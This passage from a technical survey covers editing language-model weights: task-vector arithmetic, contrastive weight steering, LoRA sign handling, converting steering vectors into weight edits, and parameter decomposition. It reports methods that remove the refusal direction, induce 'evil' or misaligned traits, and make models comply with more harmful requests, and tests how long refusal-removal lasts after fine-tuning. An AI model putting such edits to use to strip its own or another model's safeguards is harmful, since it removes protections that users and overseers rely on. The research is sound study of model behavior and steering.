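f(x; θ₀ + Σ λ_t τ_t) = g₀(x) + Σ g_t(x; λ_t τ_t)

where g_t is zero for every input that doesn't belong to task t, and g₀ is zero for every input that belongs to any of the tasks. Each task vector then affects only the inputs of its own task. Subtracting the traffic-sign vector changes how the model classifies traffic signs and leaves its answers on cars alone. The functions g_t don't have to be linear in λ_t. Disentanglement can therefore explain why an edit spares other tasks, but it doesn't guarantee that −τ has the opposite effect from τ. For that, the effect on the task itself must also keep a consistent slope through λ = 0.

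Real models have this property only approximately. To measure the error for two tasks, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues counted how often a model's prediction on one task changed when they also added the other task's vector. In CLIP, the error was small near the base weights and grew once the coefficients exceeded 1. The property seems to come from pretraining. When they fine-tuned randomly initialized networks of the smallest size, the separate models averaged 48.5% accuracy, but adding their task vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as with no training.

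If linear models are better disentangled but worse at the tasks, an obvious remedy is to train the linear model directly, which is called fine-tuning in the tangent space. The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) stays fixed during training, so the model's output changes exactly in proportion to λ, and reversing the sign of λ reverses the change. Accuracy can still change unevenly, because it depends on which output is largest. Accuracy after addition was up to 5.8 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. After subtraction, accuracy on the tasks to be forgotten was up to 13.1 points lower (10.9% instead of 24.0%), with ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged. However, the edited model has to run in its linearized form, which takes more computation than the ordinary network.

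### Coefficients for related tasks

Disentanglement is easiest to picture for unrelated tasks. When tasks are related, an edit for one affects the other, and the right sign for the coefficient depends on how they are related. In *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked out this dependence for a nonlinear transformer with only one layer and one attention head.

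Every task in their theory is to label an input +1 or −1. The input is a set of tokens, some of which match a pattern μ and some its opposite, −μ. The correct label is +1 if more tokens match μ and −1 if more match −μ. The remaining tokens are irrelevant. Two tasks have patterns μ₁ and μ₂, which are unit vectors with correlation ρ = μ₁ᵀμ₂. The edited model, θ + τ₁ + λτ₂, is meant to keep the first task and either learn or forget the second.

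- For unrelated tasks (ρ = 0), the model does both tasks well if λ is at least about 1. It does the first well and the second badly if λ is zero or negative.
- For aligned tasks (ρ > 0), about 1 − ρ is enough to learn both, since τ₁ already helps with the second task. Forgetting the second while keeping the first is provable only if ρ isn't too close to 1, and then only for small λ that is zero or positive.
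- For contradictory tasks (ρ < 0), the theory offers no λ that gives good results on both. A negative λ makes the model fail the second task and keep the first, provided its size doesn't exceed a limit proportional to 1/ρ². The paper states the other end of this range in three inconsistent ways, but all of them leave room for a negative λ.

In every case, the bound on the first task's error grows with the absolute value of λ, so a large coefficient is risky whether it is positive or negative.

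The team checked the pattern on a larger image model that classified digits as odd or even. The digits were red or green, and the link between color and parity could be absent, similar or reversed in the second task. The table shows the best coefficients from a search between −1 and 2, and each pair of accuracies lists the first task before the second.

| Second task | Best λ for learning both | Accuracy | Best λ for forgetting the second | Accuracy |
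| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated | 1.4 | 92%, 88% | −0.6 | 95%, 50% |
| Aligned | 0.2 | 96%, 92% | 0 | 95%, 91% |
| Contradictory | 0.6 | 80%, 63% | −1 | 94%, 5% |

No coefficient produced useful forgetting for the aligned tasks. For the contradictory tasks, 5% accuracy on a two-way choice means the model nearly always answered incorrectly, as one would expect from a model that had learned the opposite color rule in the first task.

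Subtracting an update can also improve a model's accuracy on a different task. Another test combined the updates from two tasks, τ₁ and τ₂, to perform a third task that resembled the first and contradicted the second. The best combination, 1.2τ₁ − 0.6τ₂, reached 91.7% accuracy on the third task, compared with 88.1% for the model fine-tuned on the first task and 92.2% for a model fine-tuned on the third.

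The theory is weakest as an account of unlearning. In the proofs the starting weights are random, so the model has no knowledge of the second task before the edit, and λ = 0, which leaves τ₂ out entirely, counts as successful forgetting for unrelated tasks. The theorem shows that subtracting τ₂ does little harm to the first task, but not that it can erase something the model learned in pretraining. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that addition failed in real image models when the starting weights were random, as they are in these proofs.

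### Contrastive weight steering

No dataset isolates a behavior such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A model fine-tuned on sycophantic answers also learns their subject matter, length and style, so subtracting its delta subtracts these along with the sycophancy.

Comparing the delta with others can reduce the problem. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) looked for output directions shared by several task vectors, then split each vector into a shared part and a unique part. Negating only the unique part of a toxic task vector reduced toxicity on one benchmark by 47% and preserved general knowledge, whereas negating the whole vector lowered scores on knowledge and reasoning tests.

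Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, make the comparison by training a second model on the opposite behavior. Their method, contrastive weight steering, subtracts one delta from the other:

v = τ₊ − τ₋ = (θ₊ − θ) − (θ₋ − θ) = θ₊ − θ₋

The edited model is θ + kv, where θ is the original model's parameters, v is the contrast τ₊ − τ₋ between two fine-tuning updates, and the coefficient k can be positive or negative. Suppose one coordinate in parameter space controls sycophancy and another controls how much the model writes in the style of the training answers. Fine-tuning on sycophantic answers gives the update τ₊ = (3, 5), and fine-tuning on blunt answers to the same questions gives τ₋ = (−2, 5). Subtracting τ₊ alone moves the model by (−3, −5), which changes its style more than its sycophancy. Subtracting v = (5, 0) changes only its sycophancy.

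Only what the two runs have in common cancels. If the sycophantic answers are also longer, the difference in length stays in v, along with any random differences between the runs.

Fierro and Roger used the method to reduce sycophancy and to induce misalignment. On inputs unlike the training data, it could often change behavior more than activation steering could before the model's general abilities declined. It also partly reversed sycophancy that had developed during fine-tuning on an unrelated task, and the model kept its gains on that task.

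In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) ran an independent comparison on two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Another language model scored each trait from 0 to 100. They chose the coefficient that raised the trait most while keeping the text reasonably coherent. Then they reversed its sign and tested whether the edit could suppress the trait when the prompt told the model to show it. The plain task vector comes from ordinary fine-tuning on examples of the trait.

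| Model and trait | Edit | No edit | Activation steering | Plain task vector | Contrastive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, sycophancy | add | 4 | 64 | 90 | 87 |
| Llama, sycophancy | subtract | 92 | 54 | 32 | 25 |
| Llama, evil | add | 0 | 14 | 96 | 91 |
| Llama, evil | subtract | 95 | 59 | 9 | 2 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | add | 4 | 90 | 60 | 91 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | subtract | 65 | 11 | 10 | 6 |
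| Qwen, evil | add | 0 | 9 | 74 | 66 |
| Qwen, evil | subtract | 70 | 13 | 24 | 0 |

Reversing the sign reversed the effect every time. Contrastive steering suppressed each trait more than the plain task vector did, as the cancellation argument predicts, and it did the same for a third trait, hallucination. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the subtraction, because the contrastive runs were shorter and used a lower learning rate, and Perin and colleagues tuned k for them. Activation steering may have been at a disadvantage on Llama's sycophancy, because they chose the highest strength they tried.

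Adding and subtracting the same direction had different side effects. Subtracting the evil direction from Qwen cut its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 78.5% to 15.7%, while adding it left accuracy at 76.7%. The sycophancy direction showed the opposite pattern, with accuracy at 63.8% after addition and 80.4% after subtraction. Subtracting the hallucination direction from Llama reduced math accuracy from 77.1% to 0.3%. Scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell by only about four points after that edit, so someone using a single benchmark could easily have missed the damage. Perin and colleagues chose these coefficients for amplification only, and smaller ones might have suppressed the traits with less loss of accuracy.

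### Personality adapters

Contrastive steering needs a pair of opposite fine-tunes. In *Persona Cartography*, Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026) trained such pairs but kept them separate, so an inverted adapter can be compared with one trained for the opposite trait. They trained one LoRA to amplify and another to suppress each of the five traits in a standard model of human personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

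*Persona Cartography* reports that, across six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, increasing each adapter's coefficient moved its trait mostly steadily in one direction, and the effects of different adapters roughly added up. Multiplying an amplifier's delta by −1 suppressed the trait. The clearest test of symmetry used Gemma-3-27B, whose responses express increasing frustration when it can't solve a problem. The inverted neuroticism amplifier affected this frustration similarly to the trained suppressor, and the inverted suppressor behaved like the amplifier.

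In parameter space, every amplifier pointed partly away from its own suppressor, but the two weren't exact opposites. A control adapter trained with instructions not to change any of the five traits still changed how often Llama 3.1 8B apologized after a user wrongly corrected it. The change was almost as large as the one the agreeableness amplifier produced.

A shared component would account for this. Suppose training adds the same vector c to every adapter, so that the amplifier is c + t and the suppressor is c − t. The inverted amplifier is then −c − t, which differs from the suppressor by 2c. Contrastive steering would take (c + t) − (c − t) = 2t and remove c. The real adapters fit this description less neatly. The researchers found a direction that separated all ten adapters from the unedited model, but shifting the adapters along it made them lose their traits instead of purifying them.

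The scale also limits how symmetric the measured effects of adding and subtracting an update can be. Unedited Llama scored 2 for openness on a scale from −4 to 4, so an edit could raise the score by only 2 points but lower it by 6.

Baines and colleagues tested how large the coefficients could be by adding five adapters at once to Llama 3.1 8B, one for each trait, with random coefficients. Knowledge scores usually held up until the coefficients added up to about 2, and a decline was much more likely beyond that. But the total was a poor predictor because the damage depended on which adapters were involved. Larger models tolerated larger coefficients.

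An update can preserve test scores and still have other side effects. Reducing agreeableness made Llama comply with more harmful requests. Increasing it reduced successful jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), but the model also refused more harmless requests. Adding the conscientiousness amplifier as well kept most of the protection with few extra refusals.

### Negating a LoRA

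To invert their adapters, Baines and colleagues multiplied the whole delta by −1. For a LoRA, that delta is the product (α/r)BA, and the adapter file usually contains the factors B and A rather than the product. Reversing the sign of one factor reverses the delta:

(−B)A = B(−A) = −BA

Reversing the signs of both B and A leaves the update BA unchanged, because (−B)(−A) = BA. For example, if B is the column (2, 1) and A is the row (3, −1), then BA has rows (6, −2) and (3, −1). The product is the same when B = (−2, −1) and A = (−3, 1). A script that multiplies every number in an adapter file by −1 therefore produces an adapter that works exactly like the original, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the behavior doesn't depend on the update's sign.

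The same problem arises with scaling, since multiplying both factors by 2 makes the delta four times as large. Multiplying only one factor by λ gives a coefficient of λ.

Subtracting one LoRA from another, as contrastive steering requires, can go wrong in a worse way. Subtracting the factors separately gives

(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ − B₁A₂ − B₂A₁

Subtracting one LoRA adapter's factors from another's gives (B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ − B₁A₂ − B₂A₁. This adds the second adapter's delta, B₂A₂, instead of subtracting it, and the last two terms mix factors from different adapters. The correct difference is B₁A₁ − B₂A₂. An editor can compute the two products before subtracting, or place B₁ and −B₂ side by side and stack A₁ on top of A₂, which gives an ordinary LoRA with up to twice the rank.

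Some adapters also include weights that aren't split into pairs of factors. Perin and colleagues, for example, trained the embedding and output layers of their models along with the LoRA factors. For such layers, the editor computes the delta directly and reverses its sign once.

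## Turning a steering vector into a weight edit

Contrastive weight steering requires two fine-tuning runs. A steering vector takes less compute to make, because it requires only a model's average activations on text with and without the behavior. But it works only if extra code adds it to the activations as the model runs. Building its effect into the weights produces an ordinary model file that runs without that code. Whether the weights can reproduce the effect exactly depends on the kind of change the steering makes.

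### Offsets and rescalings

Let h be an activation and d a unit direction in activation space. A constant offset changes h to h + αd, which adds the same amount along d for every input. A rescaling changes h to h + c d(dᵀh), which multiplies the component of h along d by 1 + c, so c = −1 removes the component and a positive c amplifies it. This is the scaled projection described earlier with the sign reversed.

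| Component along d before the edit | After an offset with α = 2 | After a rescaling with c = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 14 | 18 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −4 | −2 | −6 |

The offset moves every input toward the positive end of d, while the rescaling does nothing where the component along d is zero. Amplification therefore can't create a feature that was absent, as Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*

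The two edits also change different parts of the weights. If a module computes Wx + b, an offset changes only the bias, to b + αd. A rescaling changes the matrix to W + c d dᵀW and the bias to b + c d dᵀb. Some models, including Google's Gemma 3, have no bias in the output layer of their MLPs. A matrix M can't supply the constant offset αd instead, because Mx doubles whenever x doubles.

The update α d kᵀ can still approximate a constant offset. It adds α(kᵀx) along d, which is nearly constant if kᵀx is near 1 for typical inputs. The k with the smallest average squared error is E[xxᵀ]⁻¹E[x], where E is the average over inputs. This works well if the inputs have a large component in common. If they average to zero, the best k is zero and the matrix can't approximate an offset at all.

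Both edits are special cases of a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), which studies image generators, describes a rank-one LoRA b aᵀ in this way, with aᵀx as the strength. Setting b = d and a = c Wᵀd gives the rescaling. Other choices of a let a rank-one signed update write along d for inputs where the matrix previously wrote nothing in that direction, which a rescaling can't do.

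*WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026) states the general rule that steering folds exactly into a linear layer if it is affine. If steering changes the layer's output h to Mh + m, the weights W become MW and the bias b becomes Mb + m. Some useful edits need both M and m. In the earlier sentiment example, positive reviews had a component of 12, negative ones 8, and the mean was 10. Reflecting the component around zero sends 12 to −12, which is far from either group. Gaintseva and colleagues derive an affine reflection that leaves the mean in place. In this example, it multiplies the component by −1 and adds 20, so 12 becomes 8 and 8 becomes 12.

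Whether steering can be turned into a weight edit also depends on where it acts. An offset to the residual stream can be added to the bias of a module that writes to the stream at that point. Zhu and Khalili note that a rescaling of the stream can't be built into any single layer, because the stream also carries earlier content forward along a path with no weights. Arditi and colleagues avoided this problem by projecting the refusal direction out of every matrix that writes to the stream.

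For removal, editing all these matrices is equivalent to deleting the direction from the stream after every layer, because repeating the deletion has no further effect. The two methods differ for amplification. Multiplying the stream's component along the direction by 1.5 after each of ten layers makes the part that came from the embedding about 58 times as large, while editing the matrices makes it 1.5 times as large.

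### How much a constant offset can do

Constant offsets can have large effects when they are trained. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all the weights of four language models and used reinforcement learning on math problems to train one vector per layer, which the model adds to its residual stream. In all 16 combinations of model, training set and test set, the offsets came within seven percentage points of training all the weights, and in six they equaled or beat it. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 66.0% to 87.2% on grade-school problems with either method. A rank-4 LoRA closed most of the remaining gaps, perhaps because what it adds can vary with the input.

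Zhu and Khalili tested how much that variation matters. They trained a quadratic classifier to recognize truthful answers and steered Llama-2-7B along its gradient, 2Ax + w, where x is the activation, A is a fixed matrix and w is a fixed vector. When they replaced the gradient with its average over the training data, which makes the steering a constant offset, the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones fell from 20.4% to 13.5%. But an ordinary offset, the difference between the mean activations for truthful and untruthful answers, scored 18.8%, so most of the drop was due to the averaged gradient being a poor constant vector.

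Weight changes and steering correspond most closely for small edits. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares small changes to an MLP's input with small changes to its weights. To first order, the effects on the MLP's output have the same form, except that changing the output matrix adds a term that steering the input can't reproduce but steering the output can.

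They also found a difference that doesn't depend on size. A layer outputs x + F(x), where x is the incoming stream and F(x) is what the layer adds. Changing the layer's output weights affects only F(x), while rescaling the stream after the layer affects both terms. Suppose F(x) is x for positive x and zero otherwise. Doubling the output weights changes the layer's result from 4 to 6 when x = 2, and leaves it at −1 when x = −1. Multiplying the stream by 1.5 also changes 4 to 6, but it changes −1 to −1.5.

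### How Steer2Edit builds the update

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, convert a steering vector into many small weight edits without any training. For the attention module and the MLP in each layer, they compute a steering vector v as the difference between the module's average output in responses with the behavior and in responses without it. They then edit individual components, each of which is either one attention head's output matrix or one MLP neuron's output weights. Every component W gets a rank-one update

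ΔW = λ u kᵀ

where u is the output direction, k is the input direction and λ is the signed size.

**Output direction.** The edit should change the component's output only along v. The update always changes the output along u, so u must be parallel to v. Sun and colleagues set u = d, the unit vector in the direction of v.

**Input direction.** The product kᵀx determines how strongly the edit acts on an input x. The method assumes that the component already distinguishes relevant inputs from irrelevant ones, so the edit should act most on inputs for which W writes most along v. It therefore uses the k that maximizes the absolute correlation between the change along v and the amount W already writes along v. This k is Wᵀd, scaled to length one.

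**Signed size.** Each component gets a score g, the cosine between v and the component's output for its average input. A positive score means that the component usually writes toward v, and a negative score means that it usually writes against v. The method chooses the sizes that maximize the sum of gλ over all components, minus a penalty of t|λ| + ½sλ² for each one. The solution is

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − t, 0) / s

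With t = 0.3 and s = 0.2, a component with g = 0.5 gets λ = 1, one with g = −0.4 gets λ = −0.5, and one with g = 0.2 gets no edit. The threshold t limits the edit to components with a clear tendency, and s controls the size of the edits.

Substituting u and k into the update gives

ΔW = (λ / ‖dᵀW‖) d dᵀW

so each edit is a rescaling along d, with a sign and size specific to that component. Components that usually write toward v get amplified and those that usually write against it get weakened. For the average input, both changes move the output toward v, so the edits jointly resemble an offset even though each one is a rescaling. A single rescaling of the whole module would instead strengthen the opposing components along with the supporting ones.

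The formula can also overshoot, because λ depends on the cosine g and not on how much the component writes in absolute terms. With λ = −0.5, a component with ‖dᵀW‖ = 2 writes 75% as much along d as before. If ‖dᵀW‖ is 0.25, the same λ multiplies what the component writes along d by −1, which is a reflection.

### Steer2Edit compared with plain steering

Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with three kinds of activation steering. When they matched the methods' performance on ordinary tasks, Steer2Edit beat the best steering method on average by 17.2% on refusing harmful requests, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning.

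The refusal tests used harmful requests disguised by two jailbreak methods. The table shows results for a large language model and for a smaller model that also accepts images. Accuracy is the average over tests of math, coding and common sense.

| Model | Edit | Requests refused | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B | none | 66.6% | 51.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | steering, strength 1 | 78.9% | 48.1% |
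| Llama 2 70B | steering, strength 1.5 | 79.4% | 37.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | Steer2Edit | 97.0% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | none | 73.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | steering, strength 0.5 | 85.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Steer2Edit | 98.2% | 76.0% |

For Qwen, Steer2Edit produced many more refusals than steering at the same accuracy. For Llama, it reached a higher refusal rate than steering ever did, but accuracy fell by 16 points, with the largest losses in math and common sense. Someone who needed to keep the model's abilities might prefer the weaker steering, which lowered accuracy by less than four points.

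A general reluctance to answer doesn't fully explain the extra refusals. Without either method, the 7B version of Llama 2 refused 60.1% of harmless requests that sound risky. Steer2Edit raised this to 66.4% and moderate steering raised it to 65.8%, but the model refused 88.1% of the disguised harmful requests with Steer2Edit and 60.5% with moderate steering.

It is less clear that the gains come from editing weights instead of activations. Plain steering changes a whole module's output, while Steer2Edit changes selected components. In principle, a method that selected the same components could make the same changes while the model runs. *AUSteer*, which rescales selected activations, reached 77.2% refusals with 30.2% accuracy on the 7B model. This result falls between plain steering and Steer2Edit, which reached 88.2% refusals with 28.0% accuracy. But AUSteer also chose its own components,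 so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of choosing components from the effect of editing weights instead of activations.

Tests that changed one part of Steer2Edit at a time suggest that the choice of which components to edit matters a great deal. Sun and colleagues multiplied a score for the target behavior by a score for ordinary abilities and averaged the result over six models. The full method scored 0.427. Removing the threshold, which meant editing nearly every component, lowered the score to 0.076 and left Llama 3 8B with zero accuracy on ordinary tasks. Replacing the cosine with an unscaled product, which favors components with large outputs, gave a score of 0.039.

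Another variant, which set k to the component's average input, scored 0.309. This k makes the edit act on almost every input, much like an offset. The result seems to support rescaling, though the variant may have been at a disadvantage. If λ kept its usual sign, components with negative g would have written more strongly against v, whereas the original k weakens them.

The best edits for refusal and truthfulness changed a few attention heads, while the best edits for shorter reasoning changed many MLP neurons across the layers. Steering at a single layer hardly shortened the reasoning.

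### Turning a prompt into weights

A steering vector can also come from an instruction. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, run a model on the same text with and without an instruction such as "Sum the numbers:" and record how the attention output changes at each token. If the output is a without the instruction and a + δ with it, the first MLP matrix W normally receives a. Adding the rank-one update

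Wδaᵀ / ‖a‖²

to W makes it produce W(a + δ) from a, exactly as if the instruction were present. A matching offset of δ after the MLP reproduces the change that bypasses the MLP.

These edits are exact for one token but differ between tokens. To get a permanent edit, Mazzawi and colleagues average the δ's into a "thought vector" and find the "thought matrix" M that minimizes the sum of ‖Ma − Wδ‖² over all tokens. The solution is

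M = (Σ Wδaᵀ)(Σ aaᵀ)⁻¹

provided the inverse exists. M is a signed update that can write in directions W didn't use for those inputs, so it isn't limited to rescaling. Gemma 3 has no bias to hold the thought vector, so the method fits a change to the MLP's output matrix that approximates it.

On Gemma 3 1B, edits computed from ten examples let the model add or multiply three numbers with 100% accuracy without an instruction. Accuracy on translating single French words was 92.7%, compared with 97.4% for the unedited model with the instruction. Accuracy on naming capitals was 47.6%, compared with 79.0%.

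The method could also store new information, though not very flexibly. After an edit containing 32 invented dictionary entries, the model retrieved 91% of them when the questions used the same wording as the examples, but only 42.7% when the wording changed. The matrix evidently responded to features of the wording as well as to the entries.

### Whether the edits last

People often fine-tune models that have already been edited. Glass and colleagues tested whether two edits survive this in five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit weakened refusal by projecting the refusal direction out of the weights, completely in three Llama models and partially in the other two. The other edit shortened answers by amplifying a direction for brevity.

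Each edited model then went through ordinary training that updated all its weights. This was either supervised fine-tuning on a general set of instructions and answers, or reinforcement learning with a reward model, a second network that scores responses according to human preferences. Glass and colleagues define preservation as the share of the edit's effect that remains after training, so 1 means all of it remains and 0 means the behavior is back to its original level.

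| Stage or measure | Refusal rate | Length of brief answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original models | 0.90 | 107.8 tokens |
| After the edit | 0.06 | 60.7 tokens |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.61 | 68.6 tokens |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.07 | 59.4 tokens |
| Preservation, supervised | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Preservation, reinforcement | 0.98 | 1.03 |

Preservation differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. After supervised fine-tuning, preservation of the refusal edit ranged from −0.04 to 0.56. The brevity edit survived fully in the three Llama models, but its preservation was 0.29 in Qwen3-14B and −0.03 in SOLAR-10.7B.

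Glass and colleagues measured how much the edited matrices wrote along d before the edit, after it, and after training. On average, training reversed about 0.4% of the change made by the edit, and never more than 2%, even where the behavior had fully returned. The recovery of the behavior did not correlate significantly with the recovery of the weights. They conclude that training works around the edit instead of undoing it.

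Glass and colleagues didn't identify the new route, and it may still involve d. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights only slightly, so it probably didn't rebuild everything the projection removed. That may not have been necessary, because a small signed update can write along d from a few well-chosen inputs without restoring the original pattern dᵀW. The measurements fit this possibility. Training changed the matrices' output along d 2.9 times as much as along a random direction, but in a pattern nearly perpendicular to the original one. Glass and colleagues suspect instead that d no longer controls the recovered behavior, but they didn't test this by removing d again after training.

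The results don't show that removals are less durable than amplifications. About 260 of the 262,144 supervised training examples (0.1%) were refusals, which directly opposed the first edit, while few examples encouraged longer answers, which would have opposed the second. The first edit survived reinforcement learning, where the only pressure toward refusal came from the reward model's scores on a small number of prompts. The two kinds of training also used different data and settings, so the experiment doesn't compare the training methods themselves. A fairer test would vary the share of opposing examples and keep everything else the same.

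Control runs support part of this account. Supervised fine-tuning raised the unedited models' refusal rate only from 0.90 to 0.94, so the training data alone didn't make models refuse much more. After reinforcement learning without the edit, answers averaged 95.9 tokens, which suggests that the edit caused most of the brevity after that training. The reported controls don't include answer length after supervised fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of the 0.73 came from the training.

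Fine-tuning can weaken edits that insert facts, even when the training data is unrelated to those facts. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) removed all examples related to the edited facts and still found losses, which depended on both the training task and the editing method. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that training all the weights damaged far more factual edits than LoRA did. Edits made with AlphaEdit, which restricts its updates to directions that existing knowledge barely uses, decayed more than edits made with an earlier method, MEMIT. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL, however, training on unrelated data raised the edit success rate by 3.4 percentage points.

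## Changing only the sign or size along a fixed direction

Few experiments keep the direction of an edit fixed and vary only its sign or size. The closest ones edit single components of small language models or single skills of robot controllers.

### Parameter decomposition

There are endlessly many ways to write a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one components, and most of them reveal nothing about how the network works. Parameter decomposition looks for components that each do one small job. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed a version called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) and applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD writes each matrix as

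W = Σ b_c a_cᵀ + Δ

where component c reads along a_c and writes along b_c, and Δ is a small remainder. A matrix can have more components than it has rows or columns.

The method assumes that the model needs only a few components for any given token. A separate network estimates how much each component matters at each token, from 0 to 1. If a component doesn't matter, weakening or deleting it should leave the predictions unchanged. VPD trains the components to meet this condition by multiplying each one by a number between its importance and 1 and penalizing any change in the predictions. Other penalties keep the number of important components small.

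Some of these multipliers are random. Others come from an adversarial search for the combination that changes the predictions most. This search catches components whose effects cancel. If one component writes +5 along a direction and another writes −5, deleting both does not change the predictions, but deleting only one does.

After the decomposition, an editor can give a component b aᵀ a permanent multiplier m:

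W′ = W + (m − 1) b aᵀ

The original model has m = 1. Setting m = 0 deletes the component, m = −1 flips its sign and m = 2 doubles it. These edits all lie along one line in parameter space, so they differ only in sign and size. They are narrower than projecting b out of the matrix's output, because other components can still contribute output along b.

VPD tests only multipliers between 0 and 1. Even if deleting a component does not harm the model's performance on English text, inverting or amplifying it could.

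### Destroying a model's German with one multiplier

In 2026, Goodfire, the company behind VPD, used these multipliers in an experiment to destroy the 67-million-parameter model's ability to predict German text but not English text. Training changed only the multipliers of chosen components. It raised the loss on German text and penalized changes to the model's predictions on English text. It stopped raising the German loss at about 10.83 nats per token, the loss of a model that gives equal probability to all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

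The first attempt trained multipliers for 16 components and often ruined the model's French, Spanish and Italian as well. Most of the components' automatically generated descriptions concerned foreign languages in general, which may explain the damage. Only one description, for a component in the value matrix of the last attention layer, mentioned only German. Training that component's multiplier by itself worked better.

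Depending on the run, this single multiplier ended up either negative or far above 1. The negative multiplier brought German performance to chance level. The large positive one came close, but with a worse trade-off between German and English.

Both signs can work because pretraining had already tuned the component to predict text well, including German text, so the loss on German is probably near its minimum at m = 1 and rises on either side. As in the saliency estimates for pruning, the added loss near a minimum grows roughly with (m − 1)². By this estimate, deleting the component (m = 0) raises the loss as much as doubling it (m = 2), and inverting it (m = −1) raises the loss four times as much. The real curve is probably asymmetric, since the amplifying runs required values of m far above 1.

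Moving m that far also explains the extra damage to English. The component may respond slightly to English text, and the edit adds m − 1 times that response. Moving m from 1 to −1 changes the component's output on English text by twice its usual size, while moving it from 1 to 30, for example, changes it by 29 times.

The experiment compared trained multipliers with LoRAs and did not test deletion separately. Once German reached chance level, only the English penalty still influenced training, and it favored multipliers closer to 1. If m = 0 had been enough to reach chance level, nothing would have kept the multiplier below zero. Deleting the component would therefore probably weaken the model's German without destroying it. Chance level is also a very poor score, since a predictor based only on how common each German token is would beat it. Removing knowledge may not lower performance that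 far, whereas inverting a component pushes the predictions the wrong way.

The comparison with LoRA measured how much German text each method needed to reduce performance on German to chance while raising the loss on English by less than 0.1 nats. Each setting ran nine times, with different German text and random seeds. The last column shows results for runs with 2,048 German tokens.

| Edit | German tokens needed | Other languages damaged |
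| --- | --- | --- |
| One inverted component | 4 | Italian |
| Rank-1 LoRA on the same matrix | between 4 and 32 | French, Spanish, Italian |
| Rank-1 LoRA on every layer | 32 | French, Spanish, Italian |
| Rank-4 LoRA on every layer | 32 | the same three, less severely |

The token counts make the single component look better than it is, because VPD had already processed plenty of German text and the experimenter used the descriptions to pick the component. LoRA also overtook the 16-component edit at larger budgets.

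The damage to other languages is stronger evidence. The penalty mistakenly covered only English instead of everything except German, so nothing in the training protected French or Spanish. The LoRA confined to the same matrix damaged both languages, but the inverted component did not. Since both edits changed the same matrix, the fixed direction must have made the difference. The damage to Italian also fits this explanation, because a later look at the text that activated the component suggested that the component wasn't purely German.

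### Deleting and rewiring two completions

Deletion was enough in a study of two memorized phrases. Language models learn to complete "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd", the usual abbreviations in Python code. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) looked for the components responsible for these completions in a 12-layer model with 85 million non-embedding parameters. Their version of parameter decomposition splits up only the computation that chosen inputs need and leaves the rest of each matrix in one large remainder.

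They found 248 components that mattered for the two prompts, including some that affected only one of them. Deleting the prompt-specific components completely suppressed both completions and hardly changed the model's predictions on other text.

The result depended on how they had found the components. When they decomposed the model using only the two prompts, the components still reproduced the completions, but deleting them badly damaged the model's behavior on other text. Many different read directions give the same response on two prompts, and only a wider sample of text can show which of them stay inactive on everything else.

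Vigouroux and Sharkey also rewired the completions. Suppose b₁a₁ᵀ helps to produce "np" and b₂a₂ᵀ helps to produce "pd". Deleting the first component changes the weights by −b₁a₁ᵀ. Rewiring it changes them by

(s b₂ − b₁) a₁ᵀ

where s corrects for how strongly each component responds to its own prompt. The numpy prompt now triggers the output that used to follow the pandas prompt. Deletion is the case s = 0, so it does only half of what rewiring does. After the researchers swapped the output directions in two pairs of components, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Predictions on most other text changed very little, even where the model had expected "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons.

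Goodfire reports a similar edit to the 67-million-parameter model. One component responded to the eyes of emoticons, and redirecting its output toward the letter "o" made the model complete every emoticon as a shocked face.

Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that a short phrase with one fixed continuation is an easy target, and they expect edits to a model's knowledge of the world to take more work. They also warn that networks sometimes have several mechanisms for the same task. If a decomposition misses some of them, deleting the rest might leave the behavior in place. The model's German probably depends on many components, which may be why a single component had to be inverted to destroy it.

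### Adding and subtracting a robot skill

*Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* tests both signs of a task vector in a much larger model. The model is a vision-language-action policy, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It has about 1.4 billion parameters and can perform ten simulated tabletop tasks, such as opening a drawer or putting a bowl on a stove. The researchers trained a separate expert for each task and used the expert's delta as the task vector for that skill.

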